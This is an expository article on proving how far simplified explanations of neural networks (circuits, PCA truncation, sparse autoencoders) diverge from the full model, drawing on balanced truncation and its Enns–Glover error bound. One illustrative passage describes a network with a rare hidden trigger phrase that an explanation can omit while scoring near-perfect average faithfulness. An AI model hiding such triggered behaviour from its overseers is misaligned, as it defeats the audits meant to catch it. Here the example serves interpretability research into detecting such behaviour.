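# Proving how much behaviour a simplified explanation of a neural network leaves out

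## What a bound on an explanation's error has to state

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain what a trained neural network does by examining its internal computation. Large networks have billions of adjustable numbers, so an explanation that a person can follow has to leave out most of the computation. It may keep only a few internal directions, a few components or a short list of features. A reader cannot tell from the explanation alone whether the omitted part does almost nothing or causes a behaviour that appears very rarely.

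In control engineering, balanced truncation, a method for shrinking linear dynamical systems, comes with a proved limit on the error it introduces. Interpretability researchers have nothing as general for trained networks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists "proxy fidelity" as an open problem and suggests, as one way forward, a theory that limits how far a network's internal computation can differ from that of its simplified stand-in. Anyone proving or judging such a limit first has to settle which quantity it limits.

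### Activations and the residual stream

Most of the networks discussed here are transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits its input text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector of numbers for each token position. An *activation* is the vector a network computes at some internal point for a given input. In GPT-2 Small, an old language model that researchers still study, the main vector at each position has 768 entries and passes through 12 layers.

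Each layer has two kinds of component. Attention heads carry information from one token position to another, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms the vector at each position separately. Both add their output to a running vector, the *residual stream*. If $h_\ell(x)$ is the stream after layer $\ell$ on input $x$, then, leaving aside a rescaling step,

$$h_\ell(x) = h_0(x) + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\big(a_k(x) + m_k(x)\big),$$

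where $h_0$ represents the input tokens, and $a_k$ and $m_k$ are the contributions of the attention heads and the MLP in layer $k$. Because the stream is a sum, an experimenter can subtract one contribution, put something else in its place, and let the later layers run on the altered vector.

### From an explanation to a model that runs

One way to simplify a network is to keep only the directions in which its activations vary most. Principal component analysis (PCA) takes activations from a sample of inputs, the *calibration data*, and ranks directions by the variance along them. The analyst keeps the top $k$ directions and projects every activation onto them. If the columns of $U_k$ are these directions, $h$ becomes $U_k U_k^\top h$, apart from a correction for the mean. Dropping the lower-ranked directions is called *truncation*, and the result is a *low-rank summary*. Friedman, Lampinen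 and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, did this to an attention head in small transformers that they had trained to match brackets. They computed the directions from the vectors that the head compares (its keys and queries) on 1,000 training sequences. They projected the head's keys and queries onto the top $k$ directions, ran the rest of the network, and counted how often its prediction matched the full network's.

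A *circuit* is a subset of the network's components claimed to produce a particular behaviour. One much-studied behaviour is indirect object identification (IOI), in which the network should continue "When Anna and Ben went to the shop, Ben gave a drink to" with "Anna". To run a circuit by itself, researchers *patch* everything outside it, which means replacing those components' activations with zeros, averages, or their values on another input. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) uses values from another input. For each connection from component X to component Y outside the circuit, it subtracts X's contribution on the real prompt from Y's input and adds X's contribution on a second, "corrupted" prompt.

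A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a separate network that approximates one activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. An encoder $E$ turns the activation $h$ into a long list of coefficients, nearly all zero, and a decoder $D$ adds up the matching dictionary directions, weighted by those coefficients, to give $\hat h = D(E(h))$. The difference between $h$ and $\hat h$ is the reconstruction error. An analyst can replace $h$ with $\hat h$ and run the rest of the original network.

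All three procedures end in a *simplified model*, which is the explanation run as a model in its own right, with the discarded parts removed or replaced. It accepts the same inputs as the original, so one can compare their outputs. *Faithfulness* is how closely the simplified model reproduces the original's behaviour, on stated inputs and by a stated measure. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) defines it in much the same way for circuits, but adds the patching rule to what must be stated. An explanation in words, such as "this head copies names", must be translated into a simplified model before any bound can apply to it.

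### The five parts of a bound

An *error bound* is a number that the difference between the original and the simplified model is proved not to exceed, under stated conditions. Its conditions have to name the original model, the simplified model, the inputs covered, the measure of difference and the strength of the claim. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, fit all of this into one line. Their circuit $C$ in a network $G$ is "input-robust" if

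$$\forall z \in Z:\quad \| f_C(z \mid \overline{C} = \alpha) - f_G(z) \|_p \le \delta .$$

The original model is $f_G$. The simplified model, $f_C$, holds everything outside the circuit at the fixed patch values $\alpha$. The inputs are those in the region $Z$, made up of small balls around chosen data points. The measure is a norm of the difference between the two models' outputs, with tolerance $\delta$. The strength is given by $\forall$ ("for all"), which means the claim covers every input in $Z$.

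A bound has to name the **original model** because some bounds apply to a substitute for it. Dhor and Chen (2026), in *Intrinsic Structure*, treat a transformer's layers as steps in time, fit a linear system to its activations, and bound the error from truncating that system. A bound for the transformer itself would also have to include the error between the fitted system and the transformer.

For a circuit, the **simplified model** includes the patch values. One circuit that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso tested completes the documentation of Python functions, and seven of its ten worst results came from the same corrupted prompt. With different patch values, the same components would have formed a different simplified model with different errors.

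The **inputs** include any manipulation that is part of the test. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) cut one layer of a digit-recognition network from 512 units to the 256 with the highest variance. The test compared the cut network with the original while swapping some of the remaining units' values for the values they take on another image. When each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, the two networks chose the same digit in 99% of trials. When the chance was 50%, the same two networks agreed in 69%.

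The choice of **measure** can change a result just as much. Under the heavier swapping, Asiaee found a fidelity of 0.674 when counting disagreements and 0.578 when using a score based on the full output probabilities, a gap too wide to be explained by sampling error. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) covers explanations of single predictions, where criteria all called faithfulness can rank the same explanations differently.

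A bound on an explanation's error has to measure the size of the difference between the simplified model and the original on each input, then average those differences. Some popular measures instead compare each model with the correct answer. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* draws attention to circuits that answer correctly where the full model is wrong. If a network is right on 90% of prompts and its circuit is right on all of them, the circuit gets a perfect task score even though the two disagree on the 10% of prompts where the network fails. Averaging each model's performance separately can also hide differences. The sufficiency score that Barez and colleagues recommend divides the simplified model's average performance by the original's. If the simplified model scores higher than the original on some prompts and lower on others, this ratio can equal 1 while the models differ on every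 prompt.

The **strength** of a claim comes in three grades. A proof covers every input in the stated set. A statistical claim holds with a stated confidence. For example, if $n$ independent random tests each give a score between 0 and 1, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the observed mean lies within $\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/(2n)}$ of the true mean. This formula requires about 18,400 tests for a margin of 0.01 at 95% confidence, though Asiaee also gives methods that need far fewer when the scores vary little. A bare estimate is a figure from a sample with no stated margin of error.

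An estimate can differ greatly from what can be proved. Hadad and colleagues built circuits for four image datasets by checking agreement with the full network on sampled inputs. They then used a verifier, a program that proves or refutes statements about a network over a whole region, to test whether the agreement held throughout the neighbourhood of those inputs. It held for only 9.5% to 46.5% of the circuits, depending on the dataset. When they had the verifier check each step of the construction instead, the agreement held for every circuit.

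Three claims from these papers, set out by their parts:

| | Hadad and colleagues | Asiaee | uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | Image classifier | Digit-recognition network | GPT-2 Small |
| Simplified model | Circuit, all else set to zero | Same network, one layer cut to 256 units | IOI circuit, all else patched from a second prompt |
| Inputs | Every point near chosen images | Random image pairs with random swaps | 1,000 prompts, each paired with 1,000 corrupted prompts |
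| Measure | Difference in output scores | Same digit or not | Divergence between output probabilities |
| Strength | Proved for every input covered | Average, at 95% confidence | Largest value observed |

### Worst-case error and average error

Write $f$ for the original model, $g$ for the simplified one and $d$ for the measure of difference. The *worst-case error* over a set of inputs $Z$ and the *average error* over a distribution of inputs $D$ are

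$$E_{\text{worst}} = \sup_{x \in Z} d\big(f(x), g(x)\big), \qquad E_{\text{avg}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\big[d\big(f(x), g(x)\big)\big].$$

The supremum is the smallest number that no error in the set exceeds. For a finite set it is simply the largest error.

Take a network that behaves normally except when its input contains a certain trigger phrase, which turns up once in a million inputs. An explanation of this network describes the normal behaviour perfectly and omits the trigger. Score the error as 1 when the two models' outputs differ and 0 when they agree. Then

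$$E_{\text{avg}} = 0.999999 \times 0 + 0.000001 \times 1 = 0.000001, \qquad E_{\text{worst}} = 1.$$

Both figures are correct, although the explanation is almost perfect by the first and as bad as the scoring allows by the second. A test on 10,000 random inputs would most likely miss the trigger, but a service that handles a billion requests a day would receive it about a thousand times daily.

The average error also depends on the input distribution as well as the models. If an attacker learns the trigger and puts it in half of all requests, the average error on that traffic is 0.5. A worst-case bound over $Z$ holds for every distribution on $Z$, because the average error cannot exceed the worst-case error.

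In the other direction, an average bound does very little to limit the error on a particular input. If the average error is at most $\varepsilon$ and an input has probability $q$, the error on that input is at most $\varepsilon/q$, because the input contributes $q$ times its own error to the average. If the trigger phrase is a single input, this limit is $0.000001/0.000001 = 1$, but the scoring rule already caps the error at 1. Most individual prompts to a language model are far rarer than one in a million, so the limit for them is even looser.

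Worst-case error is also coarse. If each input is scored 0 or 1, an explanation that fails on one input has the same worst-case error as one that fails on every input. To get a useful number, one has to restrict the set $Z$ or choose a finer-grained measure.

Published circuits show a gap between average and worst-case error even when no one has planted a trigger. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso ran a million pairs of prompts through each of three circuits. They measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the circuit's output probabilities and the full model's, which is zero when the two are identical and has no upper limit. For the IOI circuit, the mean was 5.15, already far from agreement, and the maximum was 14.64. For a circuit that completes a range of years with a later year, the mean was 2.09 and the maximum 5.31. Many of the worst IOI prompts involved a kiss or a necklace, and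 the researchers suspect that components outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. The IOI prompts used only eight objects, and others might produce a larger divergence. The largest IOI value is therefore only a lower limit on the true worst case, so it can refute a proposed worst-case bound but cannot establish one.

### Why the simplified model also has to be small

A bound on error matters only together with a limit on the size of the simplified model. Without a size limit, the model could be an exact copy of the network, which has no error on any input, by any measure, but explains nothing. A rule that always gives the same output is easy to read but usually wrong.

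Researchers commonly treat smaller circuits as easier to interpret, and Hadad and colleagues guarantee minimal size separately from agreement with the network. The size guarantee comes in several strengths. In one of their examples, a toy network combines the outputs of six components by exclusive or, so equal outputs cancel in pairs. The full network returns its second input, $x_2$. A circuit of three components with outputs $x_2$, $x_1$ and $x_1$ reproduces it exactly, and removing any one of the three breaks the match. A check that removes components one at a time would therefore classify this circuit as minimal, even though removing both copies of $x_1$ leaves a single component that still matches the network.

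An explanation's size is only a proxy for how easy it is to understand. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) observes that a faithful circuit can be too large to understand. A sparse dictionary with attractive features can also fail to capture what drives the behaviour. How complex an explanation seems also depends on the reader. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) addresses this by bounding the length of a description built from the model's parts, and it keeps that length separate from faithfulness.

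Limiting both the size of an explanation and its average error tends to push out rare behaviour. Suppose that the network in the trigger example needs one extra component to recognise the phrase. Omitting that component raises the average error by only 0.000001, so a search that minimises average error plus a penalty $\lambda$ for each component will drop it whenever $\lambda$ is greater than 0.000001. The same omission raises the worst-case error by 1.

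## How balanced truncation obtains its error bound

Balanced truncation limits both the size of a simplified model and its worst-case error. An engineer chooses how many internal variables to keep, and a calculation on the original system gives an error bound that holds for every input signal. Bruce Moore proposed the method in 1981, and Dale Enns and Keith Glover independently proved its error bound in 1984.

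### The system and its two Gramians

The method applies to linear dynamical systems, which engineers use to model circuits, vibrating structures and many other things that change over time. Such a system has an input $u(t)$, an output $y(t)$ and an internal *state* $x(t)$, which is a list of $n$ numbers:

$$\dot x = Ax + Bu, \qquad y = Cx, \qquad x(0) = 0 .$$

The matrix $A$ determines how the state changes without input, $B$ how the input affects the state, and $C$ how the output depends on the state. The system is *stable* if every eigenvalue of $A$ has a negative real part, which means the state decays to zero once the input stops.

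*A Balanced Truncation Primer* (Rahn, 2001) gives the example of a pendulum that carries a partly filled tank. An exact model has to track the sloshing fluid, which takes a great many state variables. A model that only predicts how the pendulum's angle responds to a twist at the pivot probably needs far fewer.

To decide which directions of the state to drop, one needs to know how strongly inputs excite each direction and how strongly each direction affects the output. Two $n \times n$ matrices, the controllability *Gramian* $P$ and the observability Gramian $Q$, measure these:

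$$P = \int_0^\infty e^{At}BB^\top e^{A^\top t}\,dt, \qquad Q = \int_0^\infty e^{A^\top t}C^\top C e^{At}\,dt .$$

Both matrices describe energy, the integral of a signal's square over time. The least input energy that can bring the system from rest to a state $x_0$ is $x_0^\top P^{-1}x_0$. If the system starts at $x_0$ and receives no input, its output has energy $x_0^\top Q x_0$. When the input is white noise of unit strength, $P$ is also the covariance matrix of the state.

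Nobody has to compute the integrals directly. The integrand of $P$, call it $M(t)$, has derivative $AM + MA^\top$. It equals $BB^\top$ at time zero and vanishes as time goes on. Integrating the derivative therefore gives an equation for $P$, and the same step gives one for $Q$:

$$AP + PA^\top + BB^\top = 0, \qquad A^\top Q + QA + C^\top C = 0 .$$

These are the Lyapunov equations. They are linear in the unknown entries, and for a stable system each has exactly one solution.

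### Changing coordinates until the Gramians agree

Neither Gramian is enough by itself. Rahn points out that the direction with the least effect on the output may be extremely easy to excite, so a small input could push the state far enough in that direction to change the output noticeably. The Gramians also depend on units. Recording a position in millimetres instead of metres raises its variance a million-fold, although the system still turns the same inputs into the same outputs.

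Under a change of coordinates $z = Tx$, the Gramians become $TPT^\top$ and $T^{-\top}QT^{-1}$. Their product becomes $T(PQ)T^{-1}$, which has the same eigenvalues as $PQ$. The square roots of these eigenvalues,

$$\sigma_i = \sqrt{\lambda_i(PQ)}, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge \sigma_n ,$$

are the *Hankel singular values*, and no choice of units can alter them. The name comes from the Hankel operator, which, as Stanford University's lecture *Hankel Operators and Model Reduction* (2001) sets out, takes the input before time zero to the output after it. All influence of the past on the future has to pass through the state at time zero. The largest possible ratio of future output energy to past input energy is therefore the maximum of $x_0^\top Q x_0 / x_0^\top P^{-1}x_0$, which is $\sigma_1^2$.

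*Balancing* means choosing $T$ so that both Gramians become the same diagonal matrix $\Sigma$, with the Hankel singular values on its diagonal. Zhang and Li (2024), in *Quality of Approximate Balanced Truncation*, describe the usual recipe:

1. Factor the Gramians as $P = SS^\top$ and $Q = RR^\top$.
2. Compute the singular value decomposition $S^\top R = U\Sigma V^\top$.
3. Set $T = \Sigma^{-1/2}V^\top R^\top$, whose inverse is $SU\Sigma^{-1/2}$.

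In the new coordinates, a direction that is hard to excite is equally hard to see in the output. Truncation keeps the first $r$ coordinates. Split the balanced matrices into blocks, with index 1 for the kept coordinates and 2 for the rest. The simplified model is then

$$\dot x_r = A_{11}x_r + B_1u, \qquad y_r = C_1x_r .$$

In the original coordinates, this is a projection that uses one set of vectors to compute the reduced state and another to reconstruct the full state, whereas PCA's $U_kU_k^\top$ uses the same set for both.

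### The bound and what its norm measures

If $\sigma_r$ is strictly larger than $\sigma_{r+1}$, the simplified model is stable and satisfies the Enns–Glover bound:

$$\|y - y_r\| \le 2\,(\sigma_{r+1} + \dots + \sigma_n)\,\|u\| ,$$

where $\|u\|$ is the square root of the input's energy. Hankel singular values that are exactly equal count only once in the sum.

The bound covers every input signal of finite energy. The largest value of $\|y-y_r\|/\|u\|$ over all such signals is the $\mathcal H_\infty$ norm of the difference between the two systems. One can also compute it frequency by frequency. With the transfer function $G(s) = C(sI-A)^{-1}B$ for the original and $G_r$ for the simplified model,

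$$\|G - G_r\|_{\mathcal H_\infty} = \sup_{\omega}\ \big\|G(i\omega) - G_r(i\omega)\big\|_2 ,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_2$ is a matrix's largest singular value. For a system with one input and one output, this is the largest error in the response to a sine wave of unit amplitude, at whatever frequency the two models disagree most. It is a worst-case error, but the quantity it limits is total energy. A large error that lasts a very short time has little energy, so the bound does not directly limit the error at a given moment.

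The Hankel singular values can be computed before any truncation, so an engineer can set an error tolerance and use them to determine how many states to keep. They also set a minimum error for any other method, since every linear model with $r$ states has an $\mathcal H_\infty$ error of at least $\sigma_{r+1}$, as Zhang and Li recall.

### The proof, one state at a time

Suppose the system is already balanced, and drop only the last state, with Hankel singular value $\sigma$. The algebra appears in Reiter, Embree and Gugercin (2022), in *On the Tightness of the Balanced Truncation Error Bound*, who follow the standard textbook proof. Write $\Phi = (i\omega I - A_{11})^{-1}$. The error at frequency $\omega$ is

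$$G(i\omega) - G_r(i\omega) = \frac{\tilde c\,\tilde b}{\psi}, \qquad \begin{aligned}\tilde b &= A_{21}\Phi B_1 + B_2,\\ \tilde c &= C_1\Phi A_{12} + C_2,\\ \psi &= i\omega - A_{22} - A_{21}\Phi A_{12}.\end{aligned}$$

When truncation removes only one state, $\psi$ is a single complex number, $\tilde b$ is a row and $\tilde c$ is a column. The size of the error is therefore $\|\tilde c\|\,\|\tilde b\|/|\psi|$.

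The next step uses the Lyapunov equations. Multiply out $\tilde b\tilde b^*$ and replace $B_1B_1^\top$, $B_1B_2^\top$ and $B_2B_2^\top$ by the matching blocks of the first equation. Every term containing the kept Hankel singular values cancels, which leaves $\|\tilde b\|^2 = 2\sigma\,\mathrm{Re}\,\psi$. The second equation gives the same value for $\|\tilde c\|^2$. Hence

$$\big\|G(i\omega) - G_r(i\omega)\big\|_2 = 2\sigma\,\frac{\mathrm{Re}\,\psi}{|\psi|} \le 2\sigma ,$$

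because the real part of a number cannot exceed its absolute value. At zero frequency $\psi$ is real, so the error there is exactly $2\sigma$.

The same step can be repeated on the smaller model. The upper-left block of the first Lyapunov equation is $A_{11}\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_1A_{11}^\top + B_1B_1^\top = 0$, where $\Sigma_1$ holds the remaining Hankel singular values, and the second equation has a matching block. The smaller model is therefore balanced too, with the same Hankel singular values except for the one dropped. Lars Pernebo and Leonard Silverman proved in 1982 that it is also stable. Dropping the next state adds an error of at most twice its Hankel singular value, and by the triangle inequality the total error is at most the sum of the errors from each step. States that share a Hankel singular value can be dropped in one step, so the sum counts that value only once.

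Adding up the errors from each step can make the bound loose, because they may peak at different frequencies or in different outputs. Suppose a system has 100 uncoupled channels, each with its own input and output, and each channel loses one state. If the dropped Hankel singular values are distinct but all near 0.005, the true error is about 0.01, set by the worst channel, but the bound is about 1. For a class of systems with a symmetry between inputs and outputs, Opmeer and Reis (2014) proved in *A lower bound for the balanced truncation error for MIMO systems* that the error is at least twice the sum of the discarded values divided by the number of inputs, so the gap cannot be much worse than in this example.

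Sometimes the errors from the individual steps add up to exactly the bound. In a system with one input and one output, each Hankel singular value has a plus or minus sign that one can read from the balanced matrices. Reiter and colleagues proved that the bound is exact whenever all the discarded values have the same sign. They constructed a four-state system with Hankel singular values 10, 1, 0.1 and 0.01, the last two with minus signs. Dropping those two gives an error of exactly 0.22.

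### A state with 99.99% of the variance and almost no effect

A system with two uncoupled states shows how misleading a ranking by variance can be. Both states decay at rate 1, and each has its own input and output, with $A = -I$, $B = \mathrm{diag}(10,\,0.1)$ and $C = \mathrm{diag}(0.001,\,100)$. The Lyapunov equations then give $P = BB^\top/2$ and $Q = C^\top C/2$.

| | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
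| Input gain | 10 | 0.1 |
| Output gain | 0.001 | 100 |
| Variance under unit white noise (entry of $P$) | 50 | 0.005 |
| Output energy from a starting value of 1 (entry of $Q$) | 0.0000005 | 5,000 |
| Hankel singular value | 0.005 | 5 |
| Worst-case error if this state is dropped | 0.01 | 10 |

PCA on the states would keep state 1, which accounts for $50/50.005$, or 99.99%, of the variance. The channel it drops has transfer function $0.1 \times 100/(s+1) = 10/(s+1)$, whose magnitude peaks at 10 at zero frequency, so the $\mathcal H_\infty$ error is 10. The full system's $\mathcal H_\infty$ norm is also 10, so a model whose output is always zero would have the same error.

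Balanced truncation multiplies state 1 by 0.01 and state 2 by about 31.6, which makes each state's input and output gains equal, at 0.1 for state 1 and about 3.16 for state 2. It then keeps state 2 and drops state 1. The error bound is twice the Hankel singular value of state 1, or $2 \times 0.005 = 0.01$. The actual error equals this bound at zero frequency, where the gain of the dropped channel, $0.01/(s+1)$, is exactly 0.01.

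Balanced truncation does not always give the best model of its size. Here, adding a constant gain of 0.005 from the first input to the first output halves the error. The remaining difference, $0.01/(s+1) - 0.005$, equals $0.005\,(1-s)/(1+s)$, which has magnitude 0.005 at every frequency. No model with one state can have a smaller error, since $\sigma_2$ for the whole system is 0.005.

### What the bound needs

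The proof depends on linearity because it compares two systems one frequency at a time, and only a linear system is sure to respond to a sum of sine waves with the sum of its responses to each. Bilinear systems differ from linear ones only in that the input also multiplies the state. Even for these, *Infinite-dimensional bilinear and stochastic balanced truncation with error bounds* (2018) reports no known equivalent of the linear bound apart from two then-recent results in that direction, and it proves an extension of its own.

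Stability makes the integrals finite. In an unstable system a small disturbance can grow forever, so a slight mismatch between the models can produce an error of infinite energy. Restricting the integrals to a window from 0 to $\bar T$ keeps them finite, but the Enns–Glover bound no longer follows, even for a stable system. Redmann and Kürschner (2018), in *An H2-Type Error Bound for Time-Limited Balanced Truncation*, note that the simplified model may then be unstable although the original is not. They proved a different bound for the window:

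$$\max_{0\le t\le \bar T}\|y(t)-y_r(t)\| \le \varepsilon\,\|u\|, \qquad \varepsilon^2 = \int_0^{\bar T}\big\|Ce^{At}B - C_1e^{A_{11}t}B_1\big\|_F^2\,dt .$$

Here $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of squared entries. This bound limits the error at each moment, but computing it requires building the simplified model first.

The bound also requires the system to start from a zero state. With no input, the Enns–Glover bound is zero, so the full and truncated models would have to give identical outputs. But if state 1 of the example starts at 1,000, the full model's output begins at 1 and decays, while the truncated model outputs nothing. The danger is greatest for a state that inputs cannot excite at all. Its Hankel singular value is zero, so removing it adds nothing to the bound. *Balanced Truncation Model Reduction with A Priori Error Bounds for LTI Systems* (Schröder and Voigt, 2020) shows that such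 a state can still have a large effect on the output if its initial value is nonzero.

Their remedy is to treat the starting state as another input. They subtract a decaying copy of it, $x_0e^{-\alpha t}$, so that what remains starts at zero, and the subtracted part reappears as an exponentially decaying input signal. Suppose the possible starting states are $X_0z_0$ for a known matrix $X_0$. Reducing the responses to the input and to the starting state separately, to $k$ and $\ell$ states, gives

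$$\|y-y_r\| \le 2(\sigma_{k+1}+\dots+\sigma_n)\|u\| + 2(\theta_{\ell+1}+\dots+\theta_n)\|z_0\| ,$$

where the $\theta_i$ are the Hankel singular values of the system that the starting state drives. To use this bound, one has to know in advance which starting states can occur.

### Approximate Gramians

The last condition is that the Gramians be exact, and in large applications they routinely are not. Solving the Lyapunov equations in full takes a number of operations proportional to $n^3$, and Zhang and Li cite applications with millions of states. Engineers therefore compute low-rank approximations, $\tilde P = \tilde S\tilde S^\top$ and $\tilde Q = \tilde R\tilde R^\top$, and use those for balancing.

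The resulting figure is an estimate, because the proof assumes that the Lyapunov equations hold exactly. *Model Reduction of Parametric Differential-Algebraic Systems by Balanced Truncation* (2021) states that numerical errors in the Gramians invalidate the bound, and that the general effect of these errors on the Hankel singular values is an open problem. *Effective error estimation for model reduction with inhomogeneous initial conditions* (2022) adds that the usual theory no longer guarantees stability either, although the errors from low-rank approximation are negligible in many practical examples.

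Zhang and Li show that standard solvers approach the Gramians from below, which makes every computed Hankel singular value at most the true one, so the sum of the discarded values can be too small. They also warn that the dominant part of one Gramian may line up with the weakest part of the other. In the two-state example, which is an extreme case, keeping only the largest component of each Gramian gives $\tilde P = \mathrm{diag}(50, 0)$ and $\tilde Q = \mathrm{diag}(0, 5000)$. The first retains 99.99% of $P$ and the second nearly all of $Q$. Yet $\tilde S^\top\tilde R = 0$, so both computed Hankel singular values are zero, although the system's true gain is 10.

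An inequality of theirs gives warning of this. If the Gramians are off by at most $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$ in norm, the matrix $S^\top R$, and so each Hankel singular value, is off by at most

$$\max\Big\{\sqrt{\|P\|\,\epsilon_2},\ \sqrt{\|Q\|\,\epsilon_1}\Big\} + \sqrt{\epsilon_1\epsilon_2} .$$

In the example this comes to just over 5, and the larger value did fall by 5.

Zhang and Li also bound the error of the model that approximate Gramians produce. Their bound is the classical sum plus a correction that shrinks with the fourth root of the Gramian error, so reducing the correction tenfold requires Gramians that are 10,000 times more accurate. The constant in the correction needs adjusting because the derivation equates the $\mathcal H_\infty$ norm with the largest Hankel singular value. In the two-state example, the norm is 10 and the largest singular value is 5. The correction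 concerns the difference between two $r$-state models, which has at most $2r$ Hankel singular values, so by the Enns–Glover bound it is enough to multiply the correction by $4r$.

Overestimating the Gramians is safer. If $\hat P$ and $\hat Q$ are positive definite and the matrices $A\hat P + \hat PA^\top + BB^\top$ and $A^\top\hat Q + \hat QA + C^\top C$ have no positive eigenvalues, then $\hat P$ and $\hat Q$ are the exact Gramians of a larger system, with the same $A$ and extra inputs and outputs that account for the excess. The Enns–Glover bound applies to truncating this larger system. The original system's error is one block of the larger system's error, so it obeys the same bound. The discarded values have a larger sum than with exact Gramians, so the bound is looser but still proven.

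### What carries over to nonlinear systems

In a nonlinear system, the effect of a small push depends on the current state, so no fixed pair of matrices can describe all of the system's behaviour. Jacquelien Scherpen's theory of nonlinear balancing replaces the two quadratic energies with general functions of the state. Finding these functions means solving partial differential equations over the whole state space. *Model Reduction for Nonlinear Systems by Balanced Truncation of State and Gradient Covariance* (Otto, Padovan and Rowley, 2022) describes the computation as daunting beyond about 1,000 states, even with approximations. A later variant, incremental balanced truncation, has a computable error bound, but it requires a strong form of stability and energy functions that are hard to find for large systems.

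Otto and colleagues take a cheaper route and estimate two covariance matrices from simulations. Let $F(x,\bar u)$ be the outputs over the next several time steps, starting from state $x$ with inputs $\bar u$. The matrices are

$$W_x = \mathbb E\big[xx^\top\big], \qquad W_g = \mathbb E\big[\nabla_xF\,\nabla_xF^\top\big] .$$

$W_x$ measures how much the state varies along typical trajectories, and $W_g$ measures how sensitive future outputs are to changes in each direction. They transform under a change of coordinates as $P$ and $Q$ do, so the same balancing procedure works. Gradients are worth the extra computation because, if the outputs depend linearly on only $r$ of $n$ directions, $r$ random gradients are enough to find those directions, whereas identifying them from output values requires at least $n-r$ samples.

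A bound survives, in a weaker form. If the states and inputs are jointly Gaussian, the best prediction $\hat F$ from the $r$ kept coordinates satisfies

$$\mathbb E\,\|F-\hat F\|^2 \le \sigma_{r+1}^2+\dots+\sigma_n^2 ,$$

where the $\sigma_i$ now come from balancing $W_x$ and $W_g$. This limits only the average error. The prediction $\hat F$ is also not the simplified model that one would run. It averages the true outputs over everything the kept coordinates leave open, whereas a running model has to approximate the dynamics as well, and the bound does not include the error from doing so.

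Their test problems show why sensitivity matters. One has three states:

$$\dot x_1=-x_1+20x_1x_3+u,\quad \dot x_2=-2x_2+20x_2x_3+u,\quad \dot x_3=-5x_3+u,$$

with output $x_1+x_2+x_3$. The third state decays quickly and has little variance, but it multiplies the other two. Started at $(1,1,1)$ with no input, $x_1$ climbs to about 25 before it decays. With $x_3$ set to zero, $x_1$ only falls. Balancing the two covariances gave a two-state model about as accurate as one that a direct search had optimised on the training trajectories.

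The other problem is a simulated jet of fluid with 100,000 state variables. Small disturbances near the nozzle grow as the flow carries them downstream, where most of the energy is. Otto and colleagues built 40-dimensional models and tested them on 25 new trajectories. PCA reconstructed the states best at nearly all times, but the model built on it missed the growth of the disturbance. The model built by balancing a linear approximation of the flow captured the early growth, but its predictions blew up as nonlinear effects became important. The covariance method also captured the growth, and its later predictions were inaccurate but physically plausible. With some other choices of dimension, its models also blew up on some of the larger disturbances.

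They then fitted the dynamics by regression in 15 and 30 nonlinear coordinates. When the coordinates were chosen for variance alone, the forecasts were no better than predicting zero disturbance. Choosing them for sensitivity as well gave better forecasts at nearly all times, and the 15-dimensional model followed the most energetic test trajectory accurately even at late times.

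## Choosing directions by what excites them and what they affect

Some trained networks contain linear dynamical systems, and balanced truncation applies to those parts unchanged. Most networks have no such parts. For these, researchers still rank directions by how strongly inputs excite them and how strongly they affect the output, but the proof that came with balanced truncation no longer applies.

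### Layers that contain a linear recurrence

State-space models read a sequence, such as a text or the pixels of an image, one element at a time. In the simplest kind, each layer keeps a state $x_k$ and updates it with fixed matrices:

$$x_{k+1} = Ax_k + Bu_k, \qquad y_k = Cx_k + Du_k, \qquad x_0 = 0 ,$$

where $u_k$ is the layer's input at step $k$. A nonlinear function transforms $y_k$ before it reaches the next layer. The recurrence is a linear dynamical system in discrete time, and it is stable if every eigenvalue of $A$ has absolute value below 1. The Gramians solve

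$$APA^\top - P + BB^\top = 0, \qquad A^\top QA - Q + C^\top C = 0 ,$$

and the Enns–Glover bound holds as before, with $\|u\|^2$ now the sum of the squared inputs. In many of these models $A$ is diagonal. If its entries $\lambda_i$ are real, the solution is simply $P_{ij} = (BB^\top)_{ij}/(1-\lambda_i\lambda_j)$. The calculation uses only the weights, so it needs no calibration data, and the bound covers input sequences that nobody has tested.

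Massaroli, Poli and colleagues (2023), in *Laughing Hyena Distillery*, tried balanced truncation on three small language models, H3, Hyena and MultiHyena. These models rely on long convolutions, in which each output is a weighted sum of all earlier inputs. A convolution with fixed weights is a linear system, so it has Hankel singular values. In all three models the error sometimes rose as the researchers kept more states, and one MultiHyena layer showed signs of numerical instability. A rising error is compatible with the bound, which only limits how large the error can be for each number of states. Instability is more serious because the proof assumes exact arithmetic.

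For their main results, Massaroli and colleagues fitted a small recurrence to each of MultiHyena's convolutions by gradient descent. With 16 states per convolution, accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, went from 43.2% to 43.1%. With 8 states, LAMBADA accuracy fell to 0.0%, but accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing a plausible continuation, fell only from 34.1% to 32.7%. Testing the 8-state model on HellaSwag alone would have missed its complete failure on LAMBADA.

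*The Curious Case of In-Training Compression of State Space Models* (Chahine, Rus and colleagues, 2025) truncates layers while the network is still learning. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a network with 384 states per layer reached 86.5% accuracy. A network cut to about 93 states per layer early in training reached 85.7%, while one that had that size from the start reached 81.8%. In a test on handwritten digits, removing the states with the smallest Hankel singular values did little harm, but removing those with the largest did damage that the rest of training could not repair.

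The classical bound limits how much each cut changes a layer when the cut is made. Training then alters all the weights, so the bound does not limit the difference between the final small network and one trained at full size. A discarded state might also have become important later in training. Chahine and colleagues show that one training step can move a Hankel singular value only by a limited, computable amount, but over thousands of steps a small value could overtake a large one. They observed that the order mostly stayed the same but did not prove that it must.

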